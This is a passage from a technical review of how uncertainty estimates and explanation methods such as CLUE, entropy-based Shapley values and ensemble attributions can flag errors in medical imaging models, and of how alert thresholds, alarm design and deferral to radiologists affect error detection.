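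With the uncertainty score alone, the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of the wrong predictions had a low uncertainty score, which would reasonably make an expert more likely to agree. The study also had no condition without the score, so it doesn't show whether the score raised or lowered agreement with wrong predictions.

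The attribution shifted confidence in the right direction for correct predictions and for errors with high uncertainty. Its effects on confident errors were mixed. In four of the 15 responses, the experts became more confident in a wrong answer and explained that the highlighted features matched their own reasons for doubt. Experts can apparently trust an answer more when its explanation highlights doubts they share, even though these doubts should count against the answer.

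The study is too small to settle much. Every expert saw the attribution after the score, so some may have changed their minds simply because they looked at the image for longer. The experts also reported their own change in confidence instead of making a new diagnosis.

### Letting uncertainty decide when to explain

Software can also compute the uncertainty first and use it to decide whether to compute, show or withhold an explanation map.

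*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that uses epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide which explanation to show, if any. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the software withholds the explanation and tells the user that the model lacks relevant training data. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, which in this version is the most similar training case with a different label. For a shadow that could be pneumonia or collapsed lung, the radiologist would see a very similar image with the other diagnosis. If both uncertainties are low, the software shows a feature attribution, such as a heatmap.

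They tested the idea on ten small tabular data sets and on images of handwritten digits. Attributions generally changed more under small disturbances when aleatoric uncertainty was high, but the strength of this link varied widely. With one uncertainty estimate, based on each case's nearest neighbours, the correlation ranged from 0.68 on the iris flower data to −0.31 on the wine data. After they removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the correlation on the wine data rose to 0.52.

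Counterfactuals were closer to the original case when aleatoric uncertainty was high, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89 for the same estimate. This is partly true by construction, because the estimate is high when nearby training cases have mixed labels, so a similar case with a different label must be nearby. The evidence for withholding explanations consists mainly of examples, such as an attribution that made little sense for an outlier in data about types of glass.

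Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treat the decision as a matter of cost as well as reliability. Their software compares epistemic uncertainty with a threshold and then does one of two things. It can compute a cheap explanation for certain outputs and a more thorough one for uncertain outputs, or it can explain only the certain outputs. If uncertainty takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and the software skips a share $\nu$ of the explanations, the cost relative to explaining everything is

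$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1 - \nu)$$

With 50 dropout passes, 5,000 runs for each LIME explanation and half of the explanations skipped, the cost is 0.01 + 0.50 = 51%.

The researchers tested whether this removes the right explanations by adding noise to the inputs and calling an explanation stable if its ranking of features stayed similar. They used random forests and skipped the most uncertain half of the cases. The second column below follows from their reported rates.

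| Data | Stable share if every case gets an explanation | Stable share after skipping half | Stable explanations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | about 64% | 74% | 57% |
| Dry beans | about 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice varieties | about 88% | 100% | 57% |

The rule removed nearly all the unstable explanations for beans and rice, but it also discarded about four in ten of the stable ones. The improvement for wine was much smaller. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to subjective quality labels, which leave the model similarly unsure about most wines, so the uncertainty score doesn't separate stable from unstable explanations well. An experiment with photographs of tomato leaves gave consistent results, with average uncertainty rising and the saliency maps becoming less stable as the researchers added noise.

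Neither group tested whether these rules help detect wrong outputs, and neither showed the explanations to users. For a safety signal, putting more effort into explaining uncertain outputs could even be the wrong choice, because the software already has a reason to warn about them. A map is most likely to reveal something new when the model is confident and relies on a visible shortcut, so a hospital that wants to find shortcuts would do better to use the extra computation on confident outputs.

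Withholding heatmaps when the model is uncertain fits this aim better. It keeps them for cases where only a heatmap could reveal the fault, and removes those that could make a near guess look well founded. But the radiologist would then see a heatmap only when the model was confident, and might start to treat its presence as a sign that the flag is right.

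## Finding which inputs make the model unsure, and how far to trust the explanation

An uncertainty attribution, such as egRUE's feature scores, could show the radiologist whether to repeat a blurred exposure or ask a colleague about an unfamiliar implant, which an uncertainty score alone can't show. For a model that uses laboratory values, it might point to one worth measuring again.

An uncertainty attribution can only assign uncertainty to inputs that the model already uses. It might show that a missing blood test matters if the model accepts blood tests, but it can't show that a CT scan would reduce the uncertainty of a model that takes only radiographs. It also helps little when the model is confident but wrong, because there is almost no uncertainty to assign.

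### Changing the input until the model is sure

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) presents CLUE, a method that looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain, then highlights what changed. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, CLUE might redraw the lower part, which suggests that this part caused the uncertainty.

Simply moving every pixel in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest tends to produce a speckled image that makes the model certain but resembles no real digit. CLUE avoids this by searching among the compressed codes of an autoencoder, so every candidate looks roughly like the training data:

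1. Compress the uncertain input $x_0$ into a code $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into an input $\mu(z)$ and compute the model's uncertainty $H$ about it.
3. Adjust $z$ to reduce the sum of that uncertainty and the distance $d$ from the original:

$$L(z) = H\bigl(y \mid \mu(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(\mu(z), x_0\bigr)$$

4. Repeat the second and third steps up to 35 times, then highlight the differences between the final version and the original.

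The researchers tested whether CLUE helps people understand a model's uncertainty. They showed participants one case on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third. Participants answered 82% of the questions correctly when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62% when it was chosen by other people or at random, and 53% when it came from the simple gradient method. Each group had only ten people, all graduate students in machine learning. They predicted the model's behaviour and did not have to decide which measurement to repeat.

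A test without users gave more mixed results. The researchers generated artificial data so that they knew the true uncertainty, and measured how much of it each method removed for a given size of change to the input. CLUE was the best of three methods in four of ten comparisons and tied in one. It had a clear lead on images of digits, but a method that replaces selected features with their expected values did better on law-school records, which had only four features.

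CLUE also depends on a good autoencoder. In a test with a weak one, just compressing and rebuilding the image of a digit removed much of the model's uncertainty, so the highlighted differences partly showed what the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Several changes to the same input may each make the model certain, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) returns a varied set of them.

If CLUE lowers a patient's potassium value, the model would be more certain about a similar patient with lower potassium. Clinicians could easily misread this change as a sign that the laboratory made a mistake.

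### Dividing the entropy among the features

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) divides a prediction's uncertainty among the input features. Ordinary attributions can miss the source of that uncertainty completely. For example, if one feature sets the average outcome and another sets only how widely outcomes vary around it, ordinary Shapley values give the first feature all the credit, even though the second determines how far to trust the prediction.

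The solution is to calculate Shapley values for the entropy instead of the prediction. If the software knows only a subset $S$ of the features, it uses the average entropy over cases that share those values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y \mid X) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose half of all radiographs are blurred, half show only a faint shadow, and the two are independent. The model gives these probabilities of pneumonia:

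| Image | Shadow | Probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Clear | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Sharp | Faint | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Blurred | Clear | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Blurred | Faint | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The radiologist has a blurred image with a faint shadow. Its entropy is 1 bit and the average over all images is 0.57, so there are 0.43 bits of extra uncertainty to explain. Blurred images have an average entropy of 0.86, and images with a faint shadow have an average of 0.73. Adding the two features in both orders gives:

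| Order | Added by blur | Added by faintness |
|---|---|---|
| Blur first | 0.86 − 0.57 = 0.29 | 1.00 − 0.86 = 0.14 |
| Faintness first | 1.00 − 0.73 = 0.27 | 0.73 − 0.57 = 0.16 |
| Shapley value | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Blur accounts for about two thirds of the extra uncertainty, so repeating the exposure makes sense. If the new image is sharp and the shadow is still faint, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a drop of 0.53 bits, so 0.28 bits is not the expected benefit. A hospital choosing between two tests would have to estimate the drop in entropy from each one directly.

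The values also depend on how the software treats unknown features. Watson and colleagues define another version that averages the predictions before computing the entropy, which in this example gives blur 0.16 and faintness 0.11. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version is more practical because it needs only the full model, while the alternative needs the distribution of outcomes for every subset of features. The paper also extends the method to linked outputs, such as hourly temperature forecasts. Analysing each hour separately would give a score of exactly zero to a feature that affects only how strongly the hours move together.

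Watson and colleagues added noise to one feature in each of four small data sets, including ones on breast cancer and diabetes. That feature then received large positive or negative scores. In a simulation closer to the problem of choosing which test to order, five of ten features affected how predictable the outcome was. When the researchers deleted half of the values, a relevant feature still ranked above an irrelevant one about 68% of the time. This is better than chance, but a weak basis for choosing a patient's next test.

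### Comparing attributions across an ensemble

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start from an ensemble whose uncertainty is the variance of its members' outputs. They compute an ordinary attribution $e_m$ for each network $m$ and then take the covariance of these attributions:

$$R = \mathrm{Cov}_m(e_m)$$

The entry $R_{jj}$ measures how much the networks disagree about feature $j$, and $R_{jk}$ shows whether their disagreements about features $j$ and $k$ reinforce or cancel each other. If each network's attributions add up to its output, all the entries of $R$ add up to the ensemble's variance.

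Suppose two networks predict a patient's risk from temperature and white-cell count. Temperature contributes 0.6 to the first network's output and 0.2 to the second's, while white-cell count contributes 0.1 to each. The outputs are 0.7 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.04. All of that variance comes from temperature, although white-cell count also contributes to the predictions.

Now suppose that the second network attributes 0.5 to the white-cell count. Both networks then output 0.7, so the output variance is zero. Each feature still has a variance of 0.04, but the two covariance terms of −0.04 cancel these variances. A display that shows only the individual variances would present both features as sources of uncertainty in the output, even though there is none.

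Bley and colleagues nevertheless got their best results with the individual variances. They removed the features with the highest scores first and measured how quickly the ensemble's uncertainty fell. Averaged over seven data sets, the area under the uncertainty curve was 0.269, where lower is better. Applying the same attribution method directly to the variance gave 0.288, and sampled Shapley values gave 0.303. The researchers suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and become unreliable as more features are removed.

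The researchers also tested whether the method finds unfamiliar features. They trained five networks to classify faces as male or female using no pictures of people in eyeglasses, and another set using no pictures of people in hats. On faces with the item left out of training, much of the uncertainty fell on the eyeglasses or hat. After further training on such pictures, the uncertainty moved away from the item. This is encouraging for cases like the implant, but they analysed only the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most in each experiment, which favours a clear result.

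Interactions between inputs can themselves be useful. In forecasts of German electricity prices during a storm in February 2020, high renewable output and low demand together made the ensemble uncertain around midnight.

### What makes an uncertainty attribution good

Each of these groups used its own tests, which makes their methods hard to compare. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) propose a common set of criteria in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They took four from an established framework for judging ordinary explanations and added conveyance, which is whether an explanation attributes known uncertainty to the right features.

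| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Does uncertainty fall when the software removes the highest-scoring features? |
| Consistency | Do repeated runs on the same input give similar scores? |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs with similar uncertainty get similar scores? |
| Compactness | Do a few features receive most of the score? |
| Conveyance | Does a feature rise in the ranking after the researchers make it abnormal? Do the scores match a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads? |

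Consistency and the comparison with the approximation each use two measures of similarity, making eight metrics in all. Schiller and colleagues applied them to versions of Bley's method that use individual variances. They combined two ways of randomising a network with several attribution methods, and tested 500 cases each from a wine-quality data set with 11 features and a data set of handwritten digits.

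Different metrics led to opposite conclusions about the same attributions. On the wine data, repeated runs with sampled Shapley values (SHAP) had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which suggests almost perfect consistency, but the correlation between their feature rankings was only about 0.01. This is probably because the scores were spread almost evenly over the 11 features, and two nearly even lists have a high cosine similarity even when their rankings are random. LIME showed the same contrast, with figures of 0.95 and 0.12. Gradient-based methods did well on both measures.

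Bley's method treats differences between explanations as disagreement between networks, but LIME and sampled Shapley values also add random differences. These results therefore do not mean that ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations are this inconsistent.

The removal test barely separated the nearly random SHAP and LIME rankings from those of the consistent methods. With one form of randomisation, SHAP and LIME scored 0.941 and 0.947, while the consistent methods scored between 0.891 and 0.898. Removing features can also create unfamiliar inputs, which adds uncertainty. Bley's lead of 0.269 to 0.288 on a similar test is therefore weak evidence that one attribution is more faithful than another.

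On the digits, the feature rankings were perfectly repeatable, but they failed one of the conveyance tests. When the researchers inverted the colours of image patches, those patches generally fell in the ranking instead of rising. Schiller and colleagues are unsure whether the attributions or the test were at fault. Results from the two kinds of conveyance test were also almost uncorrelated. The researchers take this to mean that the tests measure different aspects of conveyance, but it could equally mean that at least one of them does not measure conveyance well.

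Their conclusion that no single metric is enough seems justified, although two small data sets can't show which combination of metrics to use. None of the metrics measures whether an attribution helps someone choose the right measurement to repeat.

### Random variation in the explanation

An explanation can be unreliable even for a confident output. LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of Shapley values) both fit a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so their results depend on the random samples.

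Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, give each feature's importance an interval instead of a single number. Their Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP treat the network's output for an altered copy $z$ as

$$f(z) = \phi^{\top} z + \varepsilon$$

where $\phi$ contains the feature importances and $\varepsilon$ is what the linear model fails to reproduce. For one case from a criminal-justice data set, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped, so the most important feature was unclear. With 2,000 copies, one feature was clearly ahead. On average, the researchers found their explanations 53% more stable than those from LIME and SHAP.

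The software could use the intervals to reject noisy explanations, withholding any whose intervals are too wide or whose leading features have overlapping intervals. Slack and colleagues also provide a formula that uses a small first sample to estimate how many more copies are needed for a given precision, so the software can decide early whether to continue. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many copies in total.

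Antorán and colleagues would reject explanations on different grounds. They argue that when a model is uncertain about its answer, an explanation of that answer may largely reflect accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, so they would explain the uncertainty instead. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) goes further and treats explaining the uncertainty as a precondition for explaining the prediction. Like the rules that Zhu and Mikriukov and their colleagues tested, these proposals withhold explanations only when the model's uncertainty is high.

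### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

Slack and colleagues prove that the intervals around the feature importances shrink to zero as the number of altered copies grows. The linear model's error instead settles at a level that depends on how badly a straight line fits the network.

Suppose a network correctly rates both very high and very low potassium as dangerous, and a patient's value is in the middle. The risk curve is U-shaped, and the best straight line through the bottom of a symmetrical U is flat, so the explanation gives potassium an importance near zero. More samples only narrow the interval around zero, and every run wrongly suggests that potassium doesn't matter. The error term would remain large, so software that rejects unreliable explanations should check it as well as the intervals.

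An explanation can also be stable because it hardly depends on the network's weights, as was true of some saliency maps in the randomisation tests, or because the network relies on the same hospital tag every time.

### When explanation methods disagree

Comparing several explanation methods may not solve the problem, because the methods often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

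Nearly all of them thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, so the researchers measured agreement on which features ranked highest. If one method lists temperature, age and white-cell count, and another lists age, temperature and potassium, they share two of three features, so feature agreement is two thirds. Rank agreement is zero because it also requires the shared features to be in the same position. Another measure is whether the methods agree that a feature raises or lowers the output.

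The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The participants worked with these methods professionally, so a clinician is unlikely to do better without help.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Gradients show the effect of a tiny change in an input, which someone may want when deciding whether to repeat a slightly inaccurate measurement. Integrated gradients compare the input with a baseline, which someone needs when asking why a patient's risk is above normal.

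Agreement between explanation methods is also limited evidence that an explanation is right, because methods with the same weakness can agree on a wrong one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but once developers have trained for agreement, they can no longer use it as an independent check.

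### Uncertainty as the foundation of explanation

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) argues that explainability researchers have neglected basic concepts of artificial intelligence, above all uncertainty.

Sokol and colleagues test their approach on counterfactual explanations, which show how a case would have to differ to get another answer. The nearest such case may be unrealistic, or so close to the decision boundary that it barely counts as different. Researchers usually fix these problems separately, but Sokol and colleagues use uncertainty for both. Cases with low epistemic uncertainty should tend to resemble known data, and those with low aleatoric uncertainty should tend to belong clearly to the other class. They built one explainer that uses only uncertainty and another that also uses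 distance from the original case. They report that both were highly competitive with existing methods on tabular data.

Bley's mathematics gives the argument some independent support. With a suitable attribution method, the spread of explanations across an ensemble adds up exactly to the variance of the ensemble's predictions, so unstable explanations and uncertain predictions can have the same source.

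An explanation built on uncertainty can be no better than the uncertainty estimate. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on the type of model, and that linear classifiers can give unjustifiably high certainty far from their training data. An explainer that relied on this certainty could recommend an absurd case unlike any real patient. More flexible models may give high uncertainty there, but the researchers describe reliable methods for estimating uncertainty as still at an early stage.

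Predictive uncertainty also doesn't measure how well an explanation fits the network. As the potassium example shows, a network can be certain and correct about a patient while a linear explanation of its answer is badly wrong. The experiments covered only counterfactuals for tabular data, so they don't show that uncertainty would improve a saliency map. The argument is a good reason to check the model's uncertainty before explaining its answer, but the software would still need a separate check on the explanation, such as Slack's error term.

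## Setting the alert threshold and the response

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alerts if the model is rarely wrong, and people who see many false alerts may stop responding to the true ones.

### Why most alerts can be false

In the earlier example, alerting on either uncertainty or the saliency map caught 76% of wrong outputs and flagged 9.75% of correct ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 outputs.

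| Model's error rate | Wrong outputs | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 76 | 965 | 7% |
| 5% | 500 | 380 | 926 | 29% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 760 | 878 | 46% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,800 | 488 | 89% |

Every row assumes the same detector, which flags 76% of wrong outputs and 9.75% of correct ones. An alert therefore multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by 0.76/0.0975, or about 7.8. At an error rate of 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 before an alert and 7.8 to 19 after it, which is a probability of 29%. For half the alerts to be true at an error rate of 1%, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.77% of correct outputs while still catching 76% of the errors.

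The hospital can change the error rate among monitored outputs by choosing which ones to monitor. About half the positive flags in the chest radiograph study were wrong, so a detector that checks only positive flags has an error rate near that of the bottom row. If it also checks all the normal results, most of which are correct, the error rate falls towards that of the top row. The positive flags in that study were also harder to sort than the ones in this example, so the share of true alerts would be lower than 89%.

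A strict threshold avoids most false alerts but misses more errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model made 34 errors on 1,000 scans. The rejection rule withheld 18 outputs, 12 of which were wrong. Two thirds of its alerts were correct even though the model's error rate was only 3.4%, but it missed 22 of the 34 errors.

### Weighing a missed error against a needless check

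Let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong, $C_M$ the cost of missing an error and $C_F$ the cost of a needless check. Staying silent has an expected cost of $pC_M$, and an alert has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$. An alert is worthwhile when the first is larger, which means when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a missed error does as much harm as 19 needless checks, the alert threshold should be a 1/20, or 5%, probability of error. With this threshold, 19 of every 20 borderline alerts are false, but the total harm is still lower than with any other threshold, so a high share of false alerts doesn't by itself show that the threshold is wrong.

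The rule needs a calibrated probability of error. Most warning scores, such as entropy or the share of a heatmap outside the chest, are not probabilities. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, gives the equivalent rule for any score $s$:

$$\frac{P(s \mid \text{wrong})}{P(s \mid \text{right})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's error rate. Changing the threshold does not make the score any better at ranking wrong outputs above right ones, which the theory calls the detector's sensitivity.

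Suppose the uncertainty scores follow the two bell curves used earlier, and a missed error is as bad as 19 needless checks. The table shows what happens when a hospital chooses the best threshold for an error rate of 5% and then uses it where the error rate is 1%. Losses are totaled over 10,000 outputs, with each needless check counted as 1.

| Error rate | Threshold | Errors caught | False alerts | Total cost |
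|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Best for 5% | 414 of 500 | 1,627 | about 3,250 |
| 1% | Best for 5% | 83 of 100 | 1,696 | about 2,020 |
| 1% | Best for 1% | 53 of 100 | 341 | about 1,230 |
| 1% | No alerts at all | 0 of 100 | 0 | 1,900 |

The alerts cost more than having none at the old threshold, but save about a third at the right one. Agreeing on the cost ratio is the difficult part in practice, because a missed pneumonia and ten minutes of a radiologist's time have no common unit. A hospital that doesn't discuss the ratio still chooses one implicitly when it sets a threshold.

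### When review time is limited

The best threshold for a 5% error rate produces about 2,040 alerts, of which 414 are true. If the radiologists can check only 500 outputs, the hospital has to raise the threshold until 500 alerts remain, and about 244 of those would be true. The share of true alerts rises from about a fifth to about half, but the radiologists find about 170 fewer errors.

The value of each extra check falls as reviewers work down the list. *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* reports that the model's accuracy was about 95% after it rejected the least confident 4% of its outputs, 97.27% after it rejected 16% and 99.48% after it rejected 50%. Per 1,000 slides, the extra checks catch approximately the following numbers of errors.

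| Slides sent for review | Errors left in the rest | Errors among the added slides | Share of added slides with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | – | – |
| 40 | 48 | 17 | 43% |
| 160 | 23 | 25 | 21% |
| 500 | 3 | 20 | 6% |

If a missed error is four times as bad as a needless check, the threshold is 20%, and the laboratory should stop checking before it reaches 160 slides. If a missed error is 19 times as bad, many of the next 340 slides are worth checking too. A laboratory that can review only 40 slides is acting as though a missed error were only slightly worse than a needless check. Calculating the ratio implied by its review capacity could help the laboratory argue for more staff.

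Always reviewing the 40 most uncertain slides keeps the workload steady, but the number of alerts can't rise when the model gets worse. A fixed score threshold allows the number to rise, though reviewers may not have time for the extra cases.

### How people respond to alarms

These calculations assume that someone acts on every alert. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the alarm and the person as two detectors in a row, with the person examining a case more closely after the alarm sounds. They showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone can be a poor one for the two together, because a sensitive alarm adds to the person's workload and changes how they judge each case.

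Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms while busy with another task. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The others tended to respond to every alarm or to none.

The best rule would change if radiologists used probability matching, which means checking a random selection of alerts in proportion to how often alerts are true. The strict rule below, which alerts only when both scores are high, caught 24% of errors and flagged 0.25% of correct outputs in the earlier example.

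| Error rate | Rule | Alerts | Share true | Alerts checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Either score | 1,306 | 29% | 380 | 111 |
| 5% | Both scores | 144 | 83% | 120 | 100 |
| 1% | Either score | 1,041 | 7% | 76 | 6 |
| 1% | Both scores | 49 | 49% | 24 | 12 |

At a 5% error rate, the strict rule finds nearly as many errors with a third of the checks. At 1%, it finds twice as many. Real radiologists would probably do better, since they can glance at the image and choose which alerts to pursue.

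Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is not acting when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance. For example, a radiologist who has seen many false alerts would ignore them, while one who has missed an error because no alert appeared would go back to checking every image.

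In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether the two are independent. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than the miss-prone aid did. The students apparently took the false alarms as evidence that the whole aid was poor. They were working in a laboratory, with little at stake.

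Professionals do not always stop responding to alerts when many are false. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Controllers can judge a conflict from their own radar display, so they don't depend on the alert alone. A radiologist is in a similar position when the AI's error is visible on the image, but not when the image is ambiguous.

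Radiologists can also rely too much on the alerts. In the example with a 5% error rate, 120 of the 8,694 outputs without an alert are wrong. That is 1.4%, so a radiologist can reasonably spend less time on these outputs. But the 120 include the errors the model made with high confidence, and a radiologist who assumes that an output without an alert is correct has no other protection against them.

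### Alarms with several levels

A *likelihood alarm* has more than two states, such as "possible error" and "probable error". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants did a tracking task and also judged whether four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automated monitor used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

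Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared likelihood alarms with two-state alarms. Participants trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more often and did better on both tasks when using them. Being able to check alerts against the raw data improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm, but checking hurt their other task only with two-state alarms. With likelihood alarms, they presumably saved their checks for the doubtful cases.

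More alert levels do not always help. In *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty*, Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2025) let people choose whether to request support on each trial of a visual classification task. The support was a separate yes/no cue, a separate likelihood cue, or a likelihood cue built into the material they were judging. Participants requested support more often when it was accurate, when the material was hard to judge, and when the cue was built into the material.

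Participants distinguished the two classes best with the built-in likelihood cue. The separate likelihood cue contained more information than the yes/no cue, but participants requested it less often and performed worse with it. Ben Yaakov and colleagues therefore recommend a yes/no cue when designers can't build the likelihood into the display. This qualifies the case for graded alarms, although participants had to request the cue, whereas an alarm sounds automatically.

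An earlier conference abstract with the same title (Ben-Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer, 2023) describes an online experiment with 171 participants and the same three designs. Those participants also looked for more information when the events were uncertain.

If a safety signal appears only on request, people may miss it when the model is wrong, because they request support when they themselves are unsure. A radiologist who finds the model's answer convincing would have little reason to open the uncertainty display. However, Marusich, Files and colleagues, in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, list on-request support among "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgments and encourage people to think before accepting advice. One compromise would be to give the model's recommendation on request but show alerts automatically.

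### Choosing the response

A more burdensome response needs a higher alert threshold. Suppose a missed error counts as a loss of 100 units, a second reading as 1 and a CT scan as 10. The second reading finds 80% of errors and the scan finds 95%. If $p$ is the probability of an error, the second reading is worthwhile when $80p > 1$, or when $p$ is above 1.25%. The scan is better than the second reading only when $95p - 10 > 80p - 1$, or when $p$ is above 60%. Each level of a likelihood alarm can then correspond to a different action.

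**A second reading** is useful for errors that another person can see. These include errors the model made with high confidence, if the hospital selects some images for second reading at random. It helps less if the second reader sees the model's answer first and accepts it for the same reasons the first reader did.

**An extra measurement** is appropriate when the image lacks the necessary information. *Deep learning-based uncertainty quantification for quality assurance in hepatobiliary imaging-based techniques* (Singh, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that high uncertainty in liver screening could lead to more imaging or an earlier follow-up, while in diagnosis it could give a case priority for a specialist's opinion.

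Deferral removes the model's answer, so it can't sway the person deciding. Verboom and colleagues tested a version of this on 41,469 mammograms from Dutch breast screening. The AI system read a mammogram alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read it when the system was unsure. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer screening*, the researchers used half the patients to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The best uncertainty measure, the entropy of the cancer probability for the most suspicious region, led to 6.6 detected cancers and 23.7 recalls per 1,000 examinations, about the same as standard double reading.

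Radiologists had to read 61.9% of the examinations under this rule. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that they would have had to read 91.1% to get similar results under a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent them the examinations with the highest cancer scores. Of the cancers found in the original screening, only one would have been missed because the system was confidently wrong. But the study simulated the rule on past examinations, and the uncertainty estimate covered only the classification of a region, not its detection. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the lead author said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist's reading.

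Deferring uncertain cases can also leave the model with cases it gets wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that on gastrointestinal images with a changed resolution, keeping only the most certain quarter of predictions raised accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%. Most of the improvement came from normal images, and the model still missed 38.9% of the abnormal images in that quarter. The paper concludes that the method reliably identifies confident normal cases, but a screening service could not accept that many misses.

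**A safe fallback**, such as slowing a car or stopping a robot arm, is for systems that can't wait for a person. The alert has to come early enough for the system to act, so the driving monitors described earlier tried to predict failures up to three seconds ahead. Stopping a robot arm in a kitchen does little harm, but sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash, so the car needs either a much higher threshold or a gentler first response.

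These responses help only if the score is related to the errors. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, the uncertainty of correct and incorrect outputs overlapped almost completely. The paper concludes that deferring the most uncertain cases would not preferentially catch its model's mistakes.

### The claim about the most uncertain 20%

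Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that flagging the most ambiguous cases for a clinician, "often the highest-entropy 20%", improves the accuracy of cancer detection by more than 8%. The original study behind this figure is unclear, as neither of the two candidate works on uncertainty in the review's reference list matches it. The editorial by Singh and colleagues does not contain the claim. Its closest figure comes from a study of fatty liver, where accuracy rose from 86.1% to 91.7% while the network marked 22.6% of cases as uncertain. *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics* (MacDonald, Foley and colleagues, 2023) identifies the type of a known cancer from gene activity rather than detecting cancer.

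*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, an early study of diabetic eye disease, found that referring the most uncertain 20% of images raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90%, compared with about 87% after referring a random 20%. *Explanation and Use of Uncertainty Quantified by Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports 94.6% accuracy on the 77% of breast tissue images with the lowest uncertainty, about six percentage points higher than on the full set.

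All of these figures cover only the cases that the model keeps, so they don't show how many patients get the right diagnosis after review. The breast tissue figures imply that the model was right on about 68% of the images it would hand over to pathologists. If pathologists were right on 80% of those, overall accuracy would rise from about 88.6% to 91.2%. It would not rise if they were also right on only 68%, and images that are hard for the model may be hard for people too.

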